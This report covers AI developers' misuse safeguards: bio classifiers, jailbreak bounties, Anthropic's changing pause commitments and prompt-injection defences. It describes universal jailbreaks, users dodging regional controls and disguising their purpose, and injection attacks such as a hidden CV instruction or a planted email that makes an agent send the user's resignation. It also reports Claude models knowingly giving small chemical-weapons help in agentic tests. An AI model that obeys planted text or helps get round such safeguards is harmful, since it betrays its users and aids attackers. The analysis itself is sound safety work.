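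OpenAI's classifiers work in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checks whether the content is dangerous. The first caught 96.0% of biology content in tests. The second caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set, but about 35% of what it flagged there was acceptable. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to miss less dangerous content. It also acknowledged that forbidden information might appear briefly in the summary of the model's reasoning before the system blocked the final answer, and that a user might assemble something dangerous from innocent-looking pieces.

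Outside testers found larger gaps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. It had help that ordinary attackers lack, including access to the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI patched all seven. The research group FAR.AI tested the system for 40 hours and found three weaknesses that defeated some layers but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

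In the next layer, OpenAI scans conversations for signs of weapons work, has specialists review suspicious accounts, bans offenders and may report extreme cases to the police. When it sent two days of red-team traffic through this process, its staff banned every active red teamer. That was an easy test, since red teamers make many obviously dangerous requests in a short time. A patient attacker with several accounts would be harder to spot. Both companies also planned to lift some restrictions for vetted scientists, which reduces the harm from wrongly refused requests but makes a stolen or misused account from one of their organisations more useful to an attacker.

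Some jailbreaks will get through, so both developers pay outsiders to report them, then try to block them quickly. Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. When it learns of one, it can use a language model to generate thousands of variations, then retrain the classifier on them. In an experiment with old attack data, this reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour, although deploying it could take days. The retrained classifier also blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced but harmless biology questions, up from 17.9%.

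Anthropic expected that, even with these repairs, a highly effective public jailbreak might be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often, which is at most about 73 days a year. Anthropic thought this tolerable because a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. But an attacker could save up questions until a jailbreak was available, and Anthropic conceded that a short period of help might be enough to produce a useful plan.

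None of these layers protects a stolen copy of the model, because anyone with the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, could run it without classifiers or account checks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. A second person must approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data are meant to make copying such large files slow enough to notice. These controls slow down employees' work but don't block customers' requests. They are not meant to stop some thieves, including state hackers who target Anthropic specifically and employees who can gain access to the systems that run the weights. Anthropic justified excluding the state hackers by arguing that the model would not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm, but that reasoning doesn't cover a thief who passes the weights on to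 someone else.

### How the layers combine

OpenAI's figures allow a rough calculation. On the hardest prompts, the model by itself gave an unsafe answer 12.1% of the time. To block one of these answers, the first monitor must recognise the subject as biology and the second must then recognise the danger, so together they catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%. If the monitors are just as good at catching the answers that slipped past training as at catching any others, the share of prompts that succeed is

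0.121 × (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4%. The three rates come from different test sets, so the result is only an illustration. The important assumption is independence, meaning that a prompt which fools the model is no more likely than any other to fool the monitors.

| Share of the model's unsafe answers that the monitors miss | Share of prompts that succeed |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent failures) | 2.4% |
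| 60% (invented figure for partly shared weaknesses) | 7.3% |
| 100% (the same prompts fool every layer) | 12.1% |

The safeguards may not fail independently. OpenAI used one classification of biological dangers both to train the model and to design its monitors, so both could miss a danger that the classification omits. The second monitor is also a language model, so the same misleading story may persuade both it and the model it monitors. Most importantly, an attacker keeps changing a prompt until it gets past every safeguard and then reuses the method, rather than choosing prompts at random.

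Suppose a novice needs answers to 50 questions, and has an independent 2.4% chance of getting each one. He should expect about one answer. He has a 70% chance of getting at least one, but almost no chance of getting most of them. With a universal jailbreak, he might get nearly all 50. The average success rate for single prompts is therefore a poor measure of the danger that most concerned both companies. The number of hours skilled people need to find a universal jailbreak is a better measure.

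### Is partial protection enough?

These safeguards made misuse harder but left a residual risk that both companies acknowledged. Whether they were enough depends partly on what would have been lost by withholding the models. The knowledge that might help an attacker also helps people develop vaccines and drugs, and most users had no interest in using the models for biology. Withholding the models would have denied all of these people their benefits to prevent a harm for which the evidence was weak. The developers could also strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the models later. Introducing the safeguards before they were clearly necessary gave the companies a chance to find and fix faults while the risk was lower. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's precautionary classification and its use of outside testers as a model for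 other developers.

The argument against release is that the companies judged their own work by standards they had written. Anthropic's policy required the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted this as placing significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and admitted that stricter readings were possible. It rejected those readings because they would impose burdens out of proportion to their benefits. That may well be right, but Anthropic made this judgment while standing to lose sales under a stricter reading. At OpenAI, an internal group decided that the safeguards had sufficiently minimised the risk, using a fuller report that the public cannot read.

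Nobody could say how much risk remained, and Anthropic wrote that confident numerical estimates of catastrophic harm were not feasible. The companies' case depended on assumptions about attackers, above all that they need long and repeated help. Nobody had tested these assumptions in a real laboratory, and if they are wrong, most of those harmed will never have agreed to the risk. Anthropic did measure added harm against the tools available in 2023 rather than its rivals' latest products, so it did not use the risks of those products to excuse its own.

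The case for releasing these two models seems stronger than the case against. The evidence that they could help a novice succeed was thin, the safeguards made a real difference in tests, and the decision was reversible. But this conclusion depends heavily on the evidence of capability being thin. If a later model could clearly take a novice through the whole process, a 20% miss rate or a jailbreak that worked for a few weeks would be much harder to defend.

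### Results before and after safeguards

Outsiders can't follow that change unless they know both what the model can do without safeguards and how well the safeguards work. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposed that developers report both. A dangerous model that reliably refuses may be acceptable on the developer's own servers, but not as an open-weight release, because users can remove the refusals. A harmless model that refuses poorly may be safe to sell, but its developer needs better safeguards before releasing its next model.

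The researchers illustrated the point with four commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Both correctly answered 70–75% of a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry, which suggests similar knowledge. When the researchers rewrote some of the questions as 39 openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with only 10–15%. Both measurements are needed to see that o1 was less likely to help with such requests but would be just as knowledgeable as GPT-4o if its safeguards failed.

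One objection is that a developer needs only one convincing argument for safety, so there is no need to test the refusals of a model that cannot do harm. Bowen and colleagues reply that the tests also help a developer plan for more capable models. Another objection is that making an unrestricted version for testing gives thieves something new to steal. Bowen and colleagues accept this but think strict security can contain the risk. Where publishing the results would be dangerous, they want developers to give them confidentially to a government agency, which would publish a summary.

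OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, helped novices answer questions about producing two biological agents. Participants took one hour-long quiz with ordinary search tools and another with ChatGPT agent. Average scores for abrin, a plant toxin, were 44.7% without the model and 50.5% with it. For anthrax, they were 37.8% and 36.9%. OpenAI found these results somewhat reassuring. But the trial was designed to detect only a large effect, and no group used the model without its safeguards. The safeguards may have blocked useful help, or an hour may have been too short for anyone to benefit. Anthropic's trial with the jailbreak could separate these explanations because it included a group that used the model without safeguards.

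Human uplift trials were rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, of seven leading developers, with running one.

### From precaution to routine

Both companies soon applied their precautions to other models. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 system, as High capability in biology. Anthropic turned to the next threshold, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. A later Claude system card lists an uplift trial in virology and testing with a US government agency, both aimed at that threshold. In a subsequent risk report, Anthropic still relied on the layers of safeguards it had introduced with Claude Opus 4 for weapons that already exist.

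Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (February 2026) reported that in Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had sometimes knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in certain settings where the model operates a computer. Developers keep giving models new tools, and a model that has learned to refuse in conversation may not refuse when it is using those tools.

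On 10 September 2026, Anthropic (2026) published the first detailed public evidence of how the account layer performs against real users, in a report on misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic said it had shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. The 154-page report includes five cases of biological research that might have aided weapons development, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards.

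These users were scientists, whereas both companies had designed their thresholds around novices. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that they had evaded controls meant to keep out users from certain regions and had disguised the purpose of their work. In May one of them asked Claude for help with a grant application for gain-of-function experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Such research can make a virus more dangerous but can also help in developing vaccines. WDBO reported that Anthropic's systems blocked the request.

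Anthropic did not name the scientists, their institutions, their countries or the biological agents involved, partly because it was unsure what the scientists intended. That was fair to people who may have been doing legitimate research, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the bans were right. The cases show that the account layer can catch people whom the regional controls missed. They don't show how many others it failed to catch, and Anthropic has no direct way of counting them.

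## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 because it judged that its new safeguards were ready. If they had not been, its policy would have required it to hold the model back and to stop training equally capable models until it had secured the weights. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models when the required safeguards are not ready. Anthropic made one in September 2023, loosened it in 2024 and dropped most of it in February 2026. Nine months later it delayed its next model, though no rule required it to.

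### The wording of 2023

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework that took effect on 19 September 2023. The company loosely based the policy's AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous biological materials. A model with more dangerous abilities would likewise need a higher level. Anthropic committed itself to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it became able to build them before it could meet the safety requirements. Scaling meant making models more capable, through either more computing power or better methods.

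Anthropic promised to pause training as well as deployment because a powerful model can do harm before release if thieves copy it or it escapes control inside the company.

Anthropic planned to test a model whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. (Effective compute measures training effort, counting better methods as well as more computation.) It aimed to have the tests raise an alarm with a sixfold margin before the danger point, so that a fourfold increase could not carry a model past that point unnoticed. If a test raised an alarm and the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the alarm was false. If it was genuine, training could not resume until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed the danger point, the company would lock down the weights and its leaders would consider deleting them.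 Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The policy's main text contained one exception. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help defend against it. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

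Anthropic's promise made no exception for ordinary competition. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that it would measure the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Three years earlier, Shevlane and Dafoe had asked AI researchers to reason the same way, by choosing the rule they would want the whole field to follow.

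Anthropic encouraged people to take the promise seriously. Its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for such policies, called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of Anthropic's own policy. Managers at the company hoped the policy would make staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, many outsiders understood the commitment as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

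### A wider exception and easier conditions

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. Its executive summary began by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". The rules for a pause were more detailed than before. If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place at once, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as switching users to a weaker model for some subjects. If those fell short, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the missing safeguards were against theft, delete the weights. It expected to need these last steps only rarely.

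Anthropic had also rewritten the exception and moved it to a footnote near the end. The exception no longer required an emergency or a rogue state. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if any other developer, without equivalent protections, passed or was "on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's danger thresholds in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including its own models' contribution, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. But it no longer promised to consult governments before acting.

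The 2023 footnote had ruled out other companies' models as an excuse. The new footnote reversed this by making them a possible reason for lowering the standard. The executive summary did not mention the change.

The standard for releasing a model had also become easier to meet. In 2023, Anthropic summarised its ASL-3 rule as not deploying a model until thorough adversarial testing found "no risk of catastrophe". By 2024, the tests had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help from the model that made them much more able to cause a catastrophe than other available tools did. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

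On 14 May 2025, in the same month that it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. The requirement had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that attackers were more likely to gain mass access to an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees were capable of stealing one. That may be a sound reason, but a developer that sets its own requirements can avoid a pause either by improving its safeguards or by lowering the requirements, and outsiders can't easily tell which a technical revision does. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) issued that day still opened its executive summary with the promise to pause.

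### Version 3.0

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic declined to commit to taking the industry-wide measures by itself.

The change matters most for models more dangerous than those Anthropic already sold. The company promised to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards. For a model that could automate AI research, it also promised research on unconventional security methods, comprehensive records of its own AI development, systematic tests of the model's behaviour, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. But it only recommended that developers be able to show that attackers, even those backed by leading states, could not cause a catastrophe with such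 a model or a stolen copy. Williams and Freund note that security against state thieves had been one of Anthropic's own future commitments under the old policy.

In two situations, Anthropic still promised to delay what it calls a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make that argument, it would wait until its own protections were at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the temptation to skip precautions is greatest.

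In place of the broader promise, Anthropic said it would publish Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Risk Reports would appear every three to six months and cover its public models and any internal ones that posed significantly greater risks. Each would describe the threats, the safeguards and the residual risk, and explain whether the benefits justified that risk. The roadmap would list goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic would publicly grade its progress but did not regard the goals as hard commitments. By April 2026 it had met two of them by launching its unconventional security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention rules could improve its safeguards.

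Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because it adds little to that risk, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain what good it does by continuing, and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument that it adds little risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees aspects of the company, must both approve the report.

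This check is useful because it stops executives from relying on the argument unnoticed. But Anthropic itself decides whether the argument played a major role. An outside review was required only if a report covered a highly capable model and also left out information readers would need to judge the risk.

Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of dangers and dropped an earlier commitment to keep assessing whether its models could carry out cyberattacks. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy. Later in 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at breaking into software, a danger for which the new policy set no threshold.

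Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it could still pause even when no rule required it to. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that in other cases the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This is an assurance about intentions, and it would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken it.

Some of the revisions strengthened outside oversight. The Trust gained the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers, and Anthropic agreed to disclose each time it redacted something from a public report. Another revision reduced scrutiny inside the company. Anthropic had promised to show unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, but changed this to at least 200 employees because some information was too sensitive to share more widely.

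Anthropic also twice revised its definition of a model that automates AI research. By July, the threshold was met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons plausibly connected to automation. The second test was not met if AI did much of the work but overall progress stayed steady. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The two promises to delay also depend on this threshold, so nobody outside the company can predict with much confidence when they would take effect.

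### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main argument concerned a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly by itself but together they produce a result none of them wants. The danger to the world, it argued, depends on what every leading developer does. If one paused to build safeguards and the others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the industry moved. The one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models and would lose its influence over the industry. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

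Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post announcing the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the science of testing was too weak to show clearly when a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high. By the time a longer laboratory study had finished, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, US politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to provide some of the protections that future models would need. Anthropic cited a report from RAND, a US research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

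Williams and Freund also report a second argument, about honesty. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers enormous costs or a pause, a company has a strong incentive not to declare it, and the public may be falsely reassured. Under the new policy, Anthropic can admit that a model is dangerous without having to stop work on it.

Events earlier that month show how the temptation could arise. One of the old thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had earlier promised. Two weeks later the new policy removed that threshold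 and kept only a more demanding one. Anthropic's staff had been making a close and subjective call about a threshold that, if crossed, would have imposed new duties on their employer. Nothing suggests that Anthropic misreported the result, and it volunteered its doubts.

The honesty argument is right about incentives, but it does not favour dropping the pause over other remedies. Anthropic could have let an outside body, which would have no sales to lose, decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. It could also have relied on its existing rule of treating a model as past a threshold unless it could show otherwise, which had worked for Claude Opus 4. Either remedy would have kept the pause in place, so Anthropic needed the collective action argument to justify removing it.

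### Small shares of a large risk

The argument from marginal risk is partly right, as an invented example shows. Suppose six developers each have a model that could guide an attacker to a catastrophic weapon. Each developer's safeguards have a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if any released model's safeguards fail, and zero if none do. If *n* developers release their models, the total risk is 20% × (1 − 0.5^*n*).

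| Developers that release (invented figures) | Total risk | Risk added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 15.0% | 5.0 points |
| 3 | 17.5% | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 18.8% | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 19.4% | 0.6 points |
| 6 | 19.7% | 0.3 points |

When all six release, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would reduce the risk by only 0.3 points. Those six reductions add up to less than two points, but the total risk is almost twenty. Each developer has calculated correctly but treated the other five releases as fixed, so most of the risk is missing from all six figures.

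Anthropic is therefore right that a lone pause may achieve very little directly. Even if three of the six paused, the risk would fall only from 19.7% to 17.5%. The example also supports Anthropic's promise to hold back a model when it has a clear lead, because the first release adds ten percentage points to the risk.

Counting releases that have not happened yet is a problem because the first developer can reduce its apparent contribution from 10 points to 0.3 by predicting that five others will soon follow. The others can make the same prediction about the first. The 2024 exception allowed this reasoning, since a developer could justify weaker safeguards by citing a rival that was only on track to pass a threshold.

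The calculation also leaves out any effect of a pause on the other developers. If one company's pause had just a 2% chance of leading the other five to pause as well, the expected risk would fall by a further 0.4 points, which is more than the direct effect. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted action on the collective problem. They expect that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending the release would not provoke the same reaction.

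Anthropic's leaders have good reason to take that possibility seriously, because the company's strategy depends on influencing its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract staff and customers until other companies adopt them. He calls these effects "very strong". If they are, a lone pause is worth more than the marginal-risk sum suggests. Amodei could reply that a company has more influence when it leads, and that a pause gives up the lead. In the example, if staying at the frontier allowed Anthropic's safety research to reduce the total risk by a full point, a pause that sacrificed this research would do more harm than good. The disagreement therefore depends on how far other developers would follow a pause and how much safety would lose if Anthropic fell behind,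 and nobody has measured either.

The argument from marginal risk is also much weaker for accidents in which a model escapes its developer's control than for misuse. An attacker whom one model refuses to help can turn to another, so each extra release adds little risk of misuse. But each company's model adds a separate risk of escape. If six companies each had a model with an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe this way, the total risk would be about 22%, and one company's pause would reduce it by more than three percentage points. Anthropic's policy nevertheless applies the same procedure to both kinds of danger.

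### Was the promise broken?

Anthropic never had to pause under the promise. It put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at what it called a reasonable cost. Critics who say that it broke its word mean that it withdrew the promise just as keeping it was about to become difficult, not that it released a model its policy prohibited.

Anthropic argues that the commitment was never unconditional. It had said from the start that it would revise the policy, and the exception had been public since 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change in that version. Others object to the word "implied", and the 2023 text supports them. In it, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause", allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, and ruled out dangerous rivals as an excuse. The 2024 footnote supports Karnofsky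 better, but Anthropic kept repeating the promise prominently and left the exception in small print. People who relied on the prominent version have a fair complaint, even if the company followed its procedure for changing the policy.

Williams and Freund reached a mixed verdict. They first reacted rather negatively, because they thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but became more favourable after studying the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better for the company to be honest about constraints than to retain a commitment it would not follow. Retaining the promise and using the exception would also have given Anthropic a reason to understate its marginal risk. They valued the Risk Reports, especially for covering models used only inside the company, and noted that Anthropic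 had not weakened any existing protection.

They still worried that Anthropic would set its own goals and grade its own progress. They suggested that it could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability. If Anthropic believed that only regulation could solve the collective problem, they added, it should have been campaigning harder for regulation. They also feared that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

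This is a persuasive argument for replacing a promise that Anthropic did not expect to keep, but a less persuasive one for being content with the replacement. A pause protects people directly, whereas a Risk Report protects them only if someone with the power to act on it reads it.

### The clauses of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, and Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within months of its own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which distinguishes conditions for halting a model's deployment from conditions for halting its development. A company can more easily accept conditions for halting deployment, because it can keep improving a model that it isn't selling.

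OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model at its High level, and a halt to further development at its Critical level until the company has specified adequate protections. But OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without them. It must then announce the change, judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's from 2024, because a rival must have already acted and OpenAI cannot lower its protections to match the rival's. Google DeepMind kept more discretion. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework noted that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

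All three companies had therefore made at least part of their promises depend on what the others did, so none of them would have to stop if each waited for the others to commit first.

### The delays of November 2026

By the autumn of 2026, several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, some of them arguing that it had pushed the industry towards AI systems that build their own successors. A few days before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared in a public statement that the company was not a safe AI lab (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The stock offering raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). On the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San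 Francisco headquarters, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, or later if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei wanted the time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Nolan reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) noted that the delay did not affect the models already on sale.

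Amodei also disclosed a separate pause on releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

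The release pause closely resembles what Anthropic promised in 2023. The company had models ready to sell, found a safeguard inadequate, and held the models back. It did this with competitors close behind, which weakens the claim that a developer cannot pause alone, at least for a short time. Investors did not seem alarmed, since the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened that day, though one morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a newly listed company. But Anthropic has not published a test that the classifiers must pass before releases resume, so outsiders cannot tell whether it will end the pause because the classifiers have improved or because it has lowered its standard.

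The training delay gained less time than its length suggests. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models the course of AI development, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because research continues while the large training run is on hold. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, added that the model probably understated the postponement slightly. The estimate also measures only the time gained, not what more than 100 reassigned engineers might accomplish with it.

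Lifland saw more promise in another of Amodei's measures. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. This slows the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. If Anthropic kept the rule throughout the period of rapid progress that the group expects, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for every leading developer. The group estimated that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. By these estimates, which are medians from very uncertain forecasts, a short wait repeated for each model seems to do more than one longer delay.

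Amodei still rejected a complete halt. He thought it was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He said he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike the 2023 promise, this one doesn't specify a test, a threshold or anyone outside Anthropic to make the decision.

He did ask the government to impose a rule much like the old promise on the whole industry, by blocking the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That would deal directly with the collective action problem, at least among American companies, and goes some way towards the campaign that Williams and Freund had called for. Lifland supported giving the government this power but preferred to limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research.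 Officials applying thresholds would have to make the same kind of contested judgements about a model's danger that Anthropic had found so difficult. Lifland also thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

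## Prompt injection: products sold with a flaw that has no known cure

Anthropic could delay its next model because nobody was using it yet. Companies that offer AI assistants for browsing the web and handling email are in a harder position, because people already use these products and nobody knows how to eliminate their vulnerability to prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone plants instructions in material that an assistant will read, and the assistant obeys them as if they came from its user.

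Suppose a recruiter asks an assistant to score job applications. One candidate gets the assistant to approve him for interview by hiding an instruction in his CV, without ever touching the recruiter's computer. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim rather than the attacker. Little harm follows if the assistant can only write a score. An assistant that can also act, called an agent, is more dangerous because it may be able to click, type and send messages in accounts where the user is already logged in.

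### Why it resists repair

Programmers have dealt with a similar flaw before, SQL injection, which researchers first described in the 1990s. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. An attacker types a command into a text box on a web page, and the database runs it. The cure is to send the website's command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

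That cure is not available for language models, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page as one stream of tokens, or fragments of text, and predicts which token comes next. It has no built-in way to tell commands from information. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training the model to give its user priority or by putting markers around outside text. But the model has only learned to respect the markers, so a cleverly worded page may still get it to ignore them. Filters that look for suspicious phrases are even weaker, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

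A strict separation would also prevent an agent from following instructions that users want it to follow, such as those in a colleague's email explaining how to book a room. The agent has to judge which of the instructions it finds to follow and which to ignore.

### What the vendors and the NCSC have admitted

David C warned on 8 December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete cure like the one for SQL injection. He advised security teams to treat it as a residual risk and to beware of any product claiming to stop it. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams against people. Atlas is OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent.

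OpenAI made this admission while announcing that it had strengthened Atlas against a new class of attacks, which it found by training a language model to attack the Atlas agent. The attacking model proposes text to plant, a simulator shows how the agent would reason and respond, and the attacking model revises the text and tries again. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked. In one demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI told the public about the attacks after it had updated the agent, and gave no figure for how often attacks still succeed.

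Some later statements have been more hopeful. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, called the new Claude Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder suggested that the model might have solved the problem for browsers. Anthropic has been more cautious in its formal reports, and in September 2026 it still wrote that any agent that can both read private data and act for its user "is exposed".

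### Success rates before and after safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, is the company's most recent report to give a comparison. It says that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it reports.

Earlier that month, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark built by the security firm Gray Swan with British and American government institutes. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose from public competitions because they worked on several models. Attackers had a success rate of 0.1% against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% within 15. When the model was operating a computer through its screen, the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%. Among other developers' models, the best had an overall rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and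 53%. The Claude models ran without their special protections against prompt injection, so these results apply to the models more than to the products.

For the effect of safeguards on browser and computer use, the July tests of Opus 5 give a direct comparison. Anthropic ran the browser test in 129 simulated environments, with ten attempts in each, and made sure that the model always saw the planted text. In the computer-use test, an automated attacker that could learn from its failures made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. These are the results with the models reasoning before they acted:

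| Model and setting | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | With safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 0% | 11 and 0 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 and 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 and 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 and 8 of 14 |

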